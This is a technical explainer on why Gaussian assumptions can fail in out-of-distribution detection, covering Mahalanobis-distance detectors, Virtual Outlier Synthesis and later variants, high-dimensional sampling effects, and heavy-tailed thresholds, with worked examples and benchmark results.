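# Why Gaussian assumptions can fail in out-of-distribution detection and outlier synthesis

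## What do these detectors do, and where does the normal distribution come in?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. A classifier that sorts images into ten kinds of object gives one of those ten answers for every image, even if the image shows something else. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and computes a single score for each input. If the score is abnormal, the system can set aside the classifier's answer and ask a person or, in a vehicle, come to a safe stop.

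In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things in an image and labels them. They used Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of driving images with classes such as cars and stop signs. Given a picture of a moose, the detector assigned the moose to one of its known classes with high confidence. The cars and signs are in-distribution (ID) data, and the moose is out-of-distribution (OOD). Ordinary training does little to prevent this mistake because it uses only ID data and rewards the network only for telling the known classes apart.

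Near-OOD inputs, such as an unfamiliar kind of truck, resemble the training data. This makes them much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, such as a frame of static.

### Features, density and thresholds

Most of the detectors discussed here work on numbers that a network computes from an image, rather than on its pixels. The network turns the image into a succession of lists of numbers. The most important is the last list before the class scores, called the image's features. The networks in the original experiments produced 512 features per image, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space and the training set becomes a cloud of points.

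The density at a location is loosely how thickly the points lie there, and formally the probability per unit of volume. Here, the likelihood of an input means the value of a fitted density at the input's features. An input that lands where the training data are very thin is a good candidate for rejection. Nobody knows the true density, and counting points will not reveal it, because cutting each of 512 axes in half already produces 2<sup>512</sup> cells, and a typical small image dataset has 50,000 training images to put in them. This makes it appealing to assume a shape for the density in advance and estimate only its parameters.

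Every score needs a threshold, which is usually set so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. FPR95, the false-positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. ID counts as "positive" here, so a moose that passes as a known object is a false positive. In Du and colleagues' driving benchmark, with unknown objects from the image collection MS-COCO, the simplest score, the classifier's highest class probability, had an FPR95 of 80.9%.

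AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input looks more ID-like than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three ID inputs lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the training data and two OOD inputs lie at 2.5 and 4. The ID input is closer in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

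A value below 50% means that the detector tends to rank inputs in the wrong order. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports an example with a distance-based detector applied to recordings of brain activity. The detector beat the classifier-based alternatives when the researchers resampled the signal or shuffled its channels, but it fell below chance when they applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. Since the score is a distance, the filtered recordings must on the whole have been closer to the class centres than the unaltered ones.

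### The normal distribution in many dimensions

In one dimension the normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the familiar bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. In *m* dimensions the mean becomes a vector $\mu$ and the spread becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The density at a point $x$ is

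$$p(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right).$$

The density depends on the point $x$ only through the expression in the exponent, $d^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which is called the squared Mahalanobis distance. Two points have the same density exactly when they have the same $d^2$.

Those surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently in the fitted model, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the distance in these coordinates as $d^2=\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i=u_i^\top(x-\mu)$ is how far the point lies from the mean in direction $i$. Setting this sum equal to a constant gives an ellipsoid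 that is longer in directions where the variance is larger. A step of a given length from the mean therefore adds more to the distance in directions where the data vary less.

A user who fits a normal distribution assumes that the data have one peak, are symmetric about it, and thin out with distance at a fixed rate, and that their contours have no bends or holes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, lists the method's main limitation as sensitivity to the covariance estimate and to "approximately elliptical assumptions".

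### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into the detector that most later researchers build on or dispute. It uses a class-conditional Gaussian model, in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution with its own mean. The basic procedure requires a trained classifier and its training data, and goes as follows.

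1. Pass every training image $x_i$ through the network, record its features $f(x_i)$, and average them within each class $c$ to get the class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, pool these deviations over all classes, and compute a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from them.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance $(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$ to every class mean.
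4. Keep the smallest. If it exceeds the threshold, reject the input.

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The second step is the shared-covariance assumption (the papers often write "tied"). The pooled matrix is an average of the classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size, so every class has the same ellipsoid around a different centre. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and giving each class its own would multiply that number by the number of classes, with no more images to estimate them from. Sharing the matrix also makes the factor in front of the exponential the same for every class, so the class with the smallest distance is the one under which the input has the highest density.

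A toy case small enough for pencil and paper has two features and two classes. Class A has four training points, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Class B is the same pattern moved eight units to the right. The class means are (0, 0) and (8, 0). Within each class the squared deviations sum to 10 for either feature and the products of the two deviations sum to 6. Adding up both classes and dividing by the eight points gives

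$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&-0.375\\-0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a displacement $(a,b)$ from a class mean, the squared distance is then $0.625a^2+0.625b^2-0.75ab$.

Now take two new inputs, P = (3, 3) and Q = (3, −3). In ordinary distance, each is 4.24 from the centre of A and 5.83 from the centre of B. P's squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.5 to A and 32.5 to B, so its score is 4.5. Q's are 18 to A and 10 to B, so its score is 10 and its nearest class is B instead of A. The scores differ because both classes are stretched along a diagonal, and P lies in that direction from the centre of A while Q lies at right angles to it.

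If the two features were normal, a share $e^{-t/2}$ of each class would lie beyond squared distance $t$ from its mean, so a threshold of about 5.99 would accept 95% of the class. That threshold accepts P and rejects Q. In practice, people set the threshold from held-out data rather than from this formula, so being wrong about the tails does not by itself change the 95% acceptance rate. The fitted normal distribution still determines the shape of the contours.

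On real networks, the plain Mahalanobis distance performed well, but a stronger version made the method famous. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They reported the share of OOD images detected, which is 100% minus FPR95. Converted to FPR95, their results were 67.5% for the highest class probability, 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, and 13.5% for ODIN, the leading rival at the time. Two additions then lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 to 3.6%. The first shifts each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance to the nearest class, which tends to widen the gap between ID and OOD images. The second combines distances from many layers in a weighted sum.

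The 3.6% also relied on tuning with 1,000 images from each of the ID and OOD sets, but a deployed system will not usually have samples of the OOD inputs it will encounter. Tuning on deliberately corrupted ID images instead raised the figure to 24.2%, still far better than ODIN's 59.7% under the same restriction.

### Why the assumption looked natural

Lee and colleagues chose normal distributions because of the form of the classifier's last layer, which in nearly all such networks is a softmax. The network gives each class $c$ a score $w_c^\top x+b_c$, where $x$ is the feature vector. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to obtain probabilities.

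Suppose that the features of class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, and that a fraction $\pi_c$ of all inputs belong to the class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as $\pi_c\,p(x\mid c)$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. Expanding the exponent of the normal density produces

$$-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

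The first term does not depend on the class. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top x+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{k}^\top x+b_{k})},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c.$$

That is exactly a softmax classifier. If each class had a different covariance, the quadratic term would remain and the two would no longer match, so the argument requires a shared covariance.

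In the toy case, with equally common classes, class A gets a score of 0 everywhere and class B gets $5x_1-3x_2-20$. At Q the scores are 0 and 4, so the softmax gives class B a probability of 98%, although the distance threshold rejects Q. At (−20, 0), class A gets practically 100%, although the squared distance to its mean is 250. Class probabilities compare classes with one another, so an input can fit every class badly and still get a high probability for one because it fits the others much worse, which is a good reason to measure distance.

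The inference from the softmax back to the normal distribution is weaker. Lee and colleagues wrote that the features of a trained network "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution", and gave two findings in support. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax. A two-dimensional map of the features also showed ten clearly separate groups. Both findings suggest that the classes are far apart, but well-separated classes of almost any shape would have produced them.

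The logic does not run backwards either. Stanford's *cs229 ml notes* (2021) make the point in a standard course on machine learning: normal classes with a shared covariance imply the logistic form (the softmax for two classes), but the logistic form does not imply normal classes. The derivation above shows why. Take any class densities of the form

$$p(x\mid c)=g(x)\exp(w_c^\top x+a_c),$$

where $g$ is some function common to all classes and $a_c$ makes each density integrate to one. The factor $g(x)$ cancels in Bayes' rule just as the quadratic term did, and the softmax is again exactly right. The normal distribution is the special case in which $g(x)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$.

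The counterexample in the Stanford notes is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. If one class has a mean count of 2, another has a mean count of 8, and both are equally common, the log-odds in favour of the second class at count $k$ are $k\log4-6$. This is a straight line in $k$, so a logistic classifier can represent the log-odds exactly. But the counts aren't normally distributed, because they are whole numbers with a skewed distribution, and the classes don't share a variance, because their variances are 2 and 8.

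OOD detection needs the factor that cancels, $g(x)$. The overall density of inputs is $g(x)$ multiplied by a sum of exponentials. The classifier's weights can determine that sum up to a constant, but they don't constrain $g$, which helps determine whether the density at a given point is high or low. Even a flawless classifier therefore leaves the density undetermined.

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with only two features so that they could plot them. The classes spread outwards from the centre like spokes, because a softmax score is an inner product and depends heavily on the angle of the feature vector. Classes that stretch in different directions cannot share one covariance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi call that assumption "implausible", though they grant that the detector works well on larger networks.

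Newer theory gives a better reason to expect tight classes. In neural collapse, a pattern seen late in training, the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the means settle at equal distances from one another. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, build on this pattern with a detector that also considers how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. On the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, it has the best results of the methods they compared on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, so the 2018 approach is still in use. But their analysis assumes only that each class fits inside a ball around its mean, which limits the cluster's size and leaves its shape open. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, rank Mahalanobis scores among the most effective for ImageNet-scale detection, but find that performance varies greatly between networks, which they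 trace to features that violate the normal assumption.

### Scoring inputs and generating outliers

The detectors described so far keep the fitted distribution fixed and compute how far out each new input lies. The same means and shared covariance can also be used to generate artificial data. Virtual Outlier Synthesis, a method by Du and colleagues, draws random feature vectors from the fitted distribution of each class, keeps those with very low density, and trains the network to treat them as unknown.

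These uses require different kinds of accuracy from the fit. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a fitted density can have very inaccurate values without affecting either metric, as long as it ranks inputs correctly. Outlier synthesis depends on where the sampled points fall. If real members of a class occupy a region where the fitted distribution assigns low density, some of the artificial outliers will land among them, and the network will be trained to reject data it should accept.

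## How are artificial outliers drawn from a fitted normal distribution?

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) creates outliers while the network trains. These outliers are feature vectors passed directly to the network's last layer, so VOS doesn't need outside images or generate its own. Du and colleagues chose features over pixels because image generators are hard to train, while a feature vector in their object detector has only 1,024 entries.

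### The procedure

The features change at every training step, so VOS fits its normal distributions to a rolling sample.

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. When new objects arrive, add their features and drop the same number of old ones.
2. Compute the mean of each queue and one shared covariance matrix, with the same formulas as the Mahalanobis detector.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 random vectors from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
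4. Compute the fitted density at every draw and keep only the least likely one.
5. Compute the class scores of the kept vectors, and update the network with a loss that separates them from real features.

An outlier is any draw whose density falls below a threshold $\epsilon$. In practice, Du and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the *t*-th smallest density in the pool of 10,000, with *t* = 1 in all their main experiments. The queues held 1,000 vectors per class for PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection with 20 kinds of object, and 300 per class for the driving images, where some classes have few examples.

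The loss works on the energy score. If $f_k(v)$ is the score of class $k$ for a feature vector $v$, the energy is

$$E(v)=-\log\sum_{k}\exp(f_k(v)).$$

Energy is low when at least one class score is high. Suppose a two-class network gives one input the scores 5 and 1, and another the scores −1 and −5. The softmax gives the first class 98% both times, because only the difference between the scores counts. The energies are −5.02 and 0.98, so the energy separates two inputs that the class probabilities cannot. (For object detection, Du and colleagues also give each class a learned weight inside the sum, since some classes are much more common than others.)

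The energy is justified as a stand-in for the log of the density, up to an unknown factor. That factor is the function $g(x)$ that cancels out of the softmax, so ordinary classification training does not constrain it. The virtual outliers partly constrain it by marking places where the energy should be high.

A small network $\phi$ turns the energy into a single number, which should be positive for outliers and negative for real features. The loss is

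$$L=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\right)\right],$$

where $v$ runs over virtual outliers and $x$ over real training objects. This is ordinary two-class classification. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, write it that way, with a target of 1 for real features and 0 for virtual outliers. (The VOS paper also prints a simpler version with step functions, whose inequalities are the wrong way round. The smooth version above is the one that trains the network.)

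The full objective is the usual detection loss plus 0.1 times $L$. Raising that weight to 0.5 lowered the detector's accuracy on known objects from 48.7 to 36.4 and raised its FPR95 to 99.3%. For PASCAL VOC, Du and colleagues add $L$ only after 12,000 of the 18,000 training steps, because they found the earlier features too poorly separated for a normal fit. After training, the detector no longer uses the fitted distributions. It scores a new object by passing the object's energy through $\phi$.

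### How far out do the outliers lie?

In one dimension, the least likely of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is far out in the tail. Only one draw in 10,000 lies more than 3.89 standard deviations from the mean, while half lie within 0.67. In 1,024 dimensions, the least likely draw is only slightly farther out than a typical one.

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw from the mean is a sum of *m* independent terms, one per dimension, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean *m* and standard deviation $\sqrt{2m}$, so its relative spread shrinks as *m* grows. The distance itself is close to $\sqrt m$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large *m* becomes, so nearly all draws fall in a thin shell. Vowels (2022), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, cites the case of 100 dimensions, where about 84% of draws lie at a distance between 9 and 11 from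 the mean and only about 0.2% lie closer than 8.

The table compares the median distance with the distance that one draw in 10,000 exceeds.

| Dimensions | Median distance | Exceeded by 1 in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.89 | 5.77 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 4.29 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 5.96 | 1.95 |
| 128 | 11.28 | 14.01 | 1.24 |
| 512 | 22.61 | 25.29 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | 31.99 | 34.66 | 1.08 |

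The gap between the two distances falls only from 3.2 to 2.7, while the typical distance grows nearly fiftyfold. In the detector's 1,024 dimensions, a virtual outlier is about 8% farther from the class mean than an ordinary draw. Two ordinary draws are about 45 units apart, while an outlier is about 47 units from an ordinary draw.

Densities give a misleading impression of this gap. The fitted density at a typical draw is about 10<sup>222</sup> times lower than at the mean, and at the outlier it is about 10<sup>39</sup> times lower still. Because densities vary so widely, Du and colleagues chose a rank instead of a value for $\epsilon$.

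In their test, raising *t* from 1 to 10 increased FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.3%, on a validation set whose OOD images were ordinary photographs with speckle noise added. Distance probably did not drive this change, so the result does not show that outliers must be as extreme as possible. Because the shell is thin, the tenth least likely draw lies at about 34.2 and the least likely at 34.7, a difference of just over 1%. Raising *t* to 10 also multiplies the number of outliers by ten, and the results in between vary irregularly (69.7% at *t* = 4, 57.6% at *t* = 5).

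The region near the mean is almost as empty as the region beyond the shell, even though the density peaks at the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) measures how untypical a single point is by taking half the absolute difference between its squared distance from the mean and the number of dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, a VOS outlier scores about 88 and the class mean scores 512. *SCOPED* (2025) defines an OOD point as one outside the typical set, which would include points too close to the centre. VOS places all its outliers on the outer side of the shell, so it offers no direct training signal about inputs like the filtered brain recordings described earlier, whose features moved towards the class centres.

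### Results on PASCAL VOC and the driving images

Du and colleagues trained a detector on PASCAL VOC and tested it on 930 images from MS-COCO that contained none of the 20 known classes. They repeated the test with the Berkeley driving images as ID data. All figures below are percentages for the same network design, a ResNet-50.

| Method | VOC: FPR95 | VOC: AUROC | Driving: FPR95 | Driving: AUROC |
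|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 84.9 |
| Energy score, no outliers | 56.9 | 83.7 | 60.1 | 77.5 |
| VOS | 47.5 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 86.9 |

On PASCAL VOC, the Mahalanobis distance does no better at the usual threshold than accepting 95% of all inputs at random, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. Yet VOS, which uses the same means and the same kind of shared covariance to generate outliers, cut the energy score's FPR95 by more than nine points. The detector's accuracy on known objects barely changed, at 48.9 with VOS and 48.7 without it.

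The Mahalanobis distance, which relies on the normal assumption, failed badly as a score in one benchmark but did tolerably in the others. On the driving images, it beat the energy score on both measures, and VOS led it by only two points of AUROC, about as much as VOS's own results varied between training runs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data for image classification, one network's FPR95, averaged over six OOD sets, was 37.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, 33.0% with energy and 24.9% with VOS. The Mahalanobis detector was also tested without the small image shift that had helped it in 2018, because the object detector's cropping step blocks the gradients the shift requires.

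### Why can a bad score still be a good source of outliers?

A Mahalanobis distance score can fail partly because its threshold must accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) objects, including some that fit their class poorly. If somewhat more than 5% of ID objects lie very far from every class mean, the threshold has to be so loose that it also accepts nearly all outliers. An AUROC of 59% with an FPR95 of 96.5% fits that pattern. VOS sets no threshold on Mahalanobis distance, so a few badly fitted objects cannot make it fail in this way.

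Errors in the covariance also affect the two uses differently. The score divides by the fitted variance in each direction, while sampling multiplies by its square root. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0025. That direction's average contribution to a real member's squared distance rises from 1 to 4. A random draw moves by about 0.05 in that direction instead of 0.1, but this difference is negligible compared with a movement of 10 in a direction with variance 100. A fitted covariance matrix with hundreds of small variances can therefore give unreliable distances and still produce sensible draws.

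This happens even if the features are perfectly normal. With ten classes and queues of 300, as for the driving images, VOS estimates a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix from 3,000 vectors. A standard result for inverses of estimated covariance matrices says that squared distances to new data are then too large by a factor of about 3,000/1,965, or 1.53. Fresh class members will appear to lie at about 39.6, *beyond* the virtual outliers at 34.7. Measured with the true covariance, the members are at 32.0 and the outliers at about 34.6, where they should be. (The Mahalanobis baseline presumably used the whole training set, so this particular error can't explain its failure on PASCAL VOC, but other errors in the small variances would act the same way.)

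Another possibility is that the outliers' exact positions matter little. Du and colleagues replaced their outliers with plain Gaussian noise, unrelated to the class fits, and got an AUROC of 86.0% on PASCAL VOC. This achieved nearly half of the improvement from 83.7% to 88.7%. Adding noise to real features instead lowered the AUROC to 68.0%, so some positions are clearly harmful.

Their test of queue length supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. With 50 vectors for each of the 20 classes, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 1,000 − 20 = 980, so it has no inverse in 1,024 dimensions. The density in step 4 is then undefined unless something is added to the matrix. The AUROC was nevertheless 77.0%, almost the same as the 77.7% with 400 vectors per class, though well below the 83.4% with 1,000 per class.

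The form of the loss mattered more than the noise experiment might suggest. When Du and colleagues kept the same outliers but treated them as a twenty-first class, FPR95 was 65.3%, worse than the plain energy score with no outliers. Much of VOS's performance may come from how it trains the energy.

### Does training bring the features closer to the model?

A more optimistic explanation is that training with VOS brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution it assumes. The loss acts on the whole network, so it can reshape the features used in the next fit. Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis*, say that this kind of training makes the features of known objects compact, so anomalies stand out by their distance from every cluster. Tighter classes would leave more empty space for unknown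 objects.

A compact class is not necessarily normally distributed. If every class shrinks to half its size around its mean, a crescent-shaped class is still crescent-shaped. The fitted covariance shrinks too, so each member's Mahalanobis distance to its own class mean stays the same. The loss acts on features only through the energy and has no term for the distance to a class mean or for the shape of a class.

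The thin shell creates a further difficulty. The energy depends on the 1,024 features only through the class scores, which are weighted sums of the features, so with 20 classes it depends on at most 20 directions in feature space. If the features of a class are exactly normal, the squared distance within those directions averages 20 for a real member, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and 23.5 for a virtual outlier, with a standard deviation of 7.3. These distributions overlap so much that even the best possible rule based on the 20 scores would rank an outlier of that class above a real member only about 64% of the time.

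This limit holds even if the features change, as long as they stay normal, because VOS refits the distribution and the outliers move with the data. If the loss separates real features from outliers well, it must be using some difference between the real features and the fitted normal distribution, so a perfect match would leave very little to learn. Training could still make the classes tighter and better separated, which would help detection, but this wouldn't show that they become Gaussian. A direct test would measure the shape of the feature distribution before and after the loss is switched on. Du and colleagues provide detection scores and two-dimensional maps of the features, but neither can show whether the features become Gaussian.

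### Later methods that kept the normal distribution

Isaac-Medina and colleagues later made the same assumption when they wanted to find unfamiliar objects without using class labels. They had no classes to fit distributions to, so they grouped the objects with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each group as a class. Then, as in VOS, they fitted a normal distribution to each group, with a separate mean but a shared covariance, drew 10,000 samples, and used the least likely one as the outlier.

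They also varied the number of draws from 50 to 10,000 and found the best recall at 300, which they took to show where the boundary between normal and abnormal objects lies. In 1,024 dimensions, though, the least likely of 50 draws would be roughly 5% farther from the mean than the median draw, compared with about 6% for 300 draws and 8% for 10,000. The experiment therefore covers a narrow range of distances, which may be why the other settings also worked fairly well.

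Their largest gains were on X-ray images of luggage. With firearms as the unknown class, their method had an average recall of 35.3% with up to 100 detections per image, against 0.1% for VOS. This gain is probably due more to the detector than to better outliers. Their system starts from a detector built to propose boxes around any object, whereas the VOS detector proposes only things that resemble its known classes, so it seldom proposes a gun. With PASCAL VOC and COCO, where unknown objects look more like known ones, VOS had the higher recall, 20.6% against 14.8%.

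*Adaptive Prompt Learning via Gaussian Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, She and Zhou, ICCV 2025) extends the idea to text. Its system, APLGOS, compares image regions with written prompts. ChatGPT rewrites a template sentence about a region and its class in many ways, and a text encoder turns each version into a vector of 1,024 numbers. APLGOS fits a normal distribution to each class's prompt vectors, again with a shared covariance, then draws samples and keeps the least likely ones as prompts for unknown objects. It does the same with image features.

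Zhang and colleagues assume that the prompt vectors are normally distributed if there are enough data. More data would improve the estimates of the mean and covariance but would not change the shape of the distribution. A set of rewritten sentences could easily form several clusters, one for each style of rewriting.

On PASCAL VOC and COCO, APLGOS had an FPR95 of 47.2%, against 48.3% for VOS when Zhang and colleagues reran it. The original VOS result was 47.5%, give or take 2.9 points between runs, so this is effectively a tie. On the driving images, with unknown objects from the OpenImages collection, APLGOS had a substantially lower FPR95 than VOS, 23.3% against 31.3%. It is hard to say how much of that improvement comes from the Gaussian draws, since APLGOS also adds a text encoder, location information, a different loss, and learned noise applied to the data before the covariance is computed.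 With a second network design on PASCAL VOC, APLGOS had an FPR95 of 46.0% at the chosen noise strength. Without noise it had 51.6%, slightly worse than the 50.5% for the rerun of VOS.

Other researchers have replaced the normal distribution but kept parts of the method. *VMF-GOS* (2026) models the directions of feature vectors with von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped distributions on a sphere. It still places its outliers two to three standard deviations above the mean of a chi-squared distribution, which the squared distances of normal draws also follow. Karzanov and Detyniecki call the reliance on a simple distribution a fundamental limitation of VOS, and warn that its outliers may overlap with real data or land in irrelevant regions. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, VOS's lead author, Du (2025), describes a 2023 successor, NPOS, as relaxing the Gaussian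 assumption and reports better results on larger datasets.

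## How much of the assumption does a detector need?

A class-conditional normal model with a shared covariance makes four assumptions: each class has one centre, its contours of equal density are ellipsoids, its tails are light (the density falls as $e^{-d^2/2}$), and every class has the same covariance. Scoring needs fewer of these than outlier synthesis does.

| Assumption | What it does for a score | What it does for artificial outliers |
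|---|---|---|
| One centre per class | Fixes the point that distances start from | Fixes the point that draws surround |
| Ellipsoidal contours | Decides which directions count as far | Decides how far draws go in each direction |
| Light tails | Converts a distance into a probability | Sets how far out the rarest draws lie |
| Equal covariance | Makes distances to different classes comparable | Gives every class outliers at the same distance |

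A class that forms two clusters or a crescent breaks the assumptions about centre and contours, and its mean may lie where there are no data. The assumptions about tails and covariances can fail even if every class is a single ellipsoid.

### Ranking doesn't need light tails

A distribution is elliptical if its density depends on the point $x$ only through a squared distance of the Mahalanobis type:

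$$p(x)=c\,h(\delta^2),\qquad \delta^2=(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $S$ is a matrix that sets the shape of the ellipsoids, $h$ sets how the density changes with distance, and $c$ is a constant. For the normal distribution, $S$ is the covariance and $h(\delta^2)=e^{-\delta^2/2}$. The multivariate t distribution has the same ellipsoids but heavier tails, with

$$h(\delta^2)=\left(1+\frac{\delta^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+m)/2}$$

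in $m$ dimensions. The number $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom, controls the tails, which are heavier when $\nu$ is small.

Both versions of $h$ decrease as $\delta^2$ grows, so a more distant point always has a lower density. If $\nu$ is above 2, the covariance of the t distribution is $S$ multiplied by $\nu/(\nu-2)$, so using the covariance in place of $S$ only divides every squared distance by the same constant. A normal distribution fitted to t-distributed data therefore gets the densities wrong but, apart from estimation error, ranks the points of a class correctly. The same holds for any elliptical distribution with a finite covariance whose density always decreases with distance. If OOD inputs are spread evenly through the feature space, no other ranking would miss fewer of them at the same rate of false alarms (rejected ID inputs).

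The ellipsoids themselves matter a good deal. In the earlier toy case, the fitted covariance gives each class a variance of 4 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. Suppose class A is normal with that covariance. The fitted ellipse that accepts 95% of the class has an area of 37.6, whereas a circle needs a radius of about 4.07 and an area of 52 to accept as much. The circle accepts the point (2.8, −2.8), almost four standard deviations out in the narrow direction, and rejects P = (3, 3), which the ellipse accepts.

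Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, made a similar comparison for spotting defects in photographs of industrial products. They took features from one layer of EfficientNet-B4, a network trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over 15 kinds of product. Ordinary distance from the mean, which assumes a spherical distribution, had an AUROC of 82.9%. Scaling each feature by its own standard deviation raised this to 85.1%, and the full Mahalanobis distance, which also uses the correlations between features, reached 96.7%.

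Heavy tails can still harm the ranking indirectly, because a few extreme points can distort the estimated covariance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit this distortion with a robust estimate. They compute the mean and covariance only from the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. They did this mainly to handle contaminated training data, but it also reduces the influence of genuine in-distribution points far out in a heavy tail.

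### Thresholds from theory do need light tails

The squared distances of a normally distributed class follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, which gives the threshold of 5.99 in the toy case. A user can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate without held-out data. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds this way to detect abnormal screens shown to agents playing Atari games.

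Heavy tails make these thresholds unreliable, especially at low target rates. The table shows an example in which one feature follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the user fits a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance.

| Cut-off, in fitted standard deviations | Normal model predicts beyond it | Real data beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 4.3% |
| 2.58 | 1% | 2.1% |
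| 3.29 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3.89 | 0.01% | 0.67% |

At a target of 5%, the error is small and even slightly favourable. At 0.01%, the real rate is 67 times the predicted one.

With many features, even the 5% threshold fails. A draw from the multivariate t distribution is a normal vector multiplied by a single random factor, which stretches or shrinks all its entries together. In 1,024 dimensions with 3 degrees of freedom, the chi-squared threshold meant to reject 5% of real members rejects about 18%. Real members also don't form a thin shell, since half lie within 20.8 units of the mean, where a normal distribution would put practically none.

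Rippel and colleagues set thresholds from the chi-squared distribution for their product photographs. They targeted a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but the actual rate was 19.3% with EfficientNet-B0 and 56.0% with the larger EfficientNet-B4. Yet B4 ranked the images better, with an AUROC of 97.1% against 93.2% for B0, so a fitted normal distribution can rank inputs well and still give a threshold that raises far too many false alarms.

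Rippel and colleagues set a threshold meant to reject 0.3% of normal images, but with B0 it rejected 99.8%. They blame the large number of features and the small number of training images. After they enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, the threshold rejected 13.5% of normal images. Heavy tails are probably not the main cause, because the extra copies help to estimate the covariance but there is no obvious reason for them to make the tails so much lighter.

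*Image Anomalies* (2018), a review of detection methods, gives a bound that holds for every distribution. It is a multivariate version of Chebyshev's inequality: with $m$ features, the chance that the squared distance reaches $\gamma$ is at most $m/\gamma$. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 5%, $\gamma$ must be $20m$. In 1,024 dimensions, the threshold is then a distance of 143, compared with 33.2 from the chi-squared formula. A detector with a threshold this loose would miss most outliers.

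### Heavy tails put outliers among real data

A correct ranking doesn't help VOS, because it samples its outliers from the tails of the fitted normal distribution. With a single feature, these outliers lie roughly 3.89 fitted standard deviations from the mean. If the feature follows the t distribution in the table, about 0.7% of the class lies farther out than that. A queue of 1,000 real members would then contain about seven such points, compared with the 0.1 expected under the normal model.

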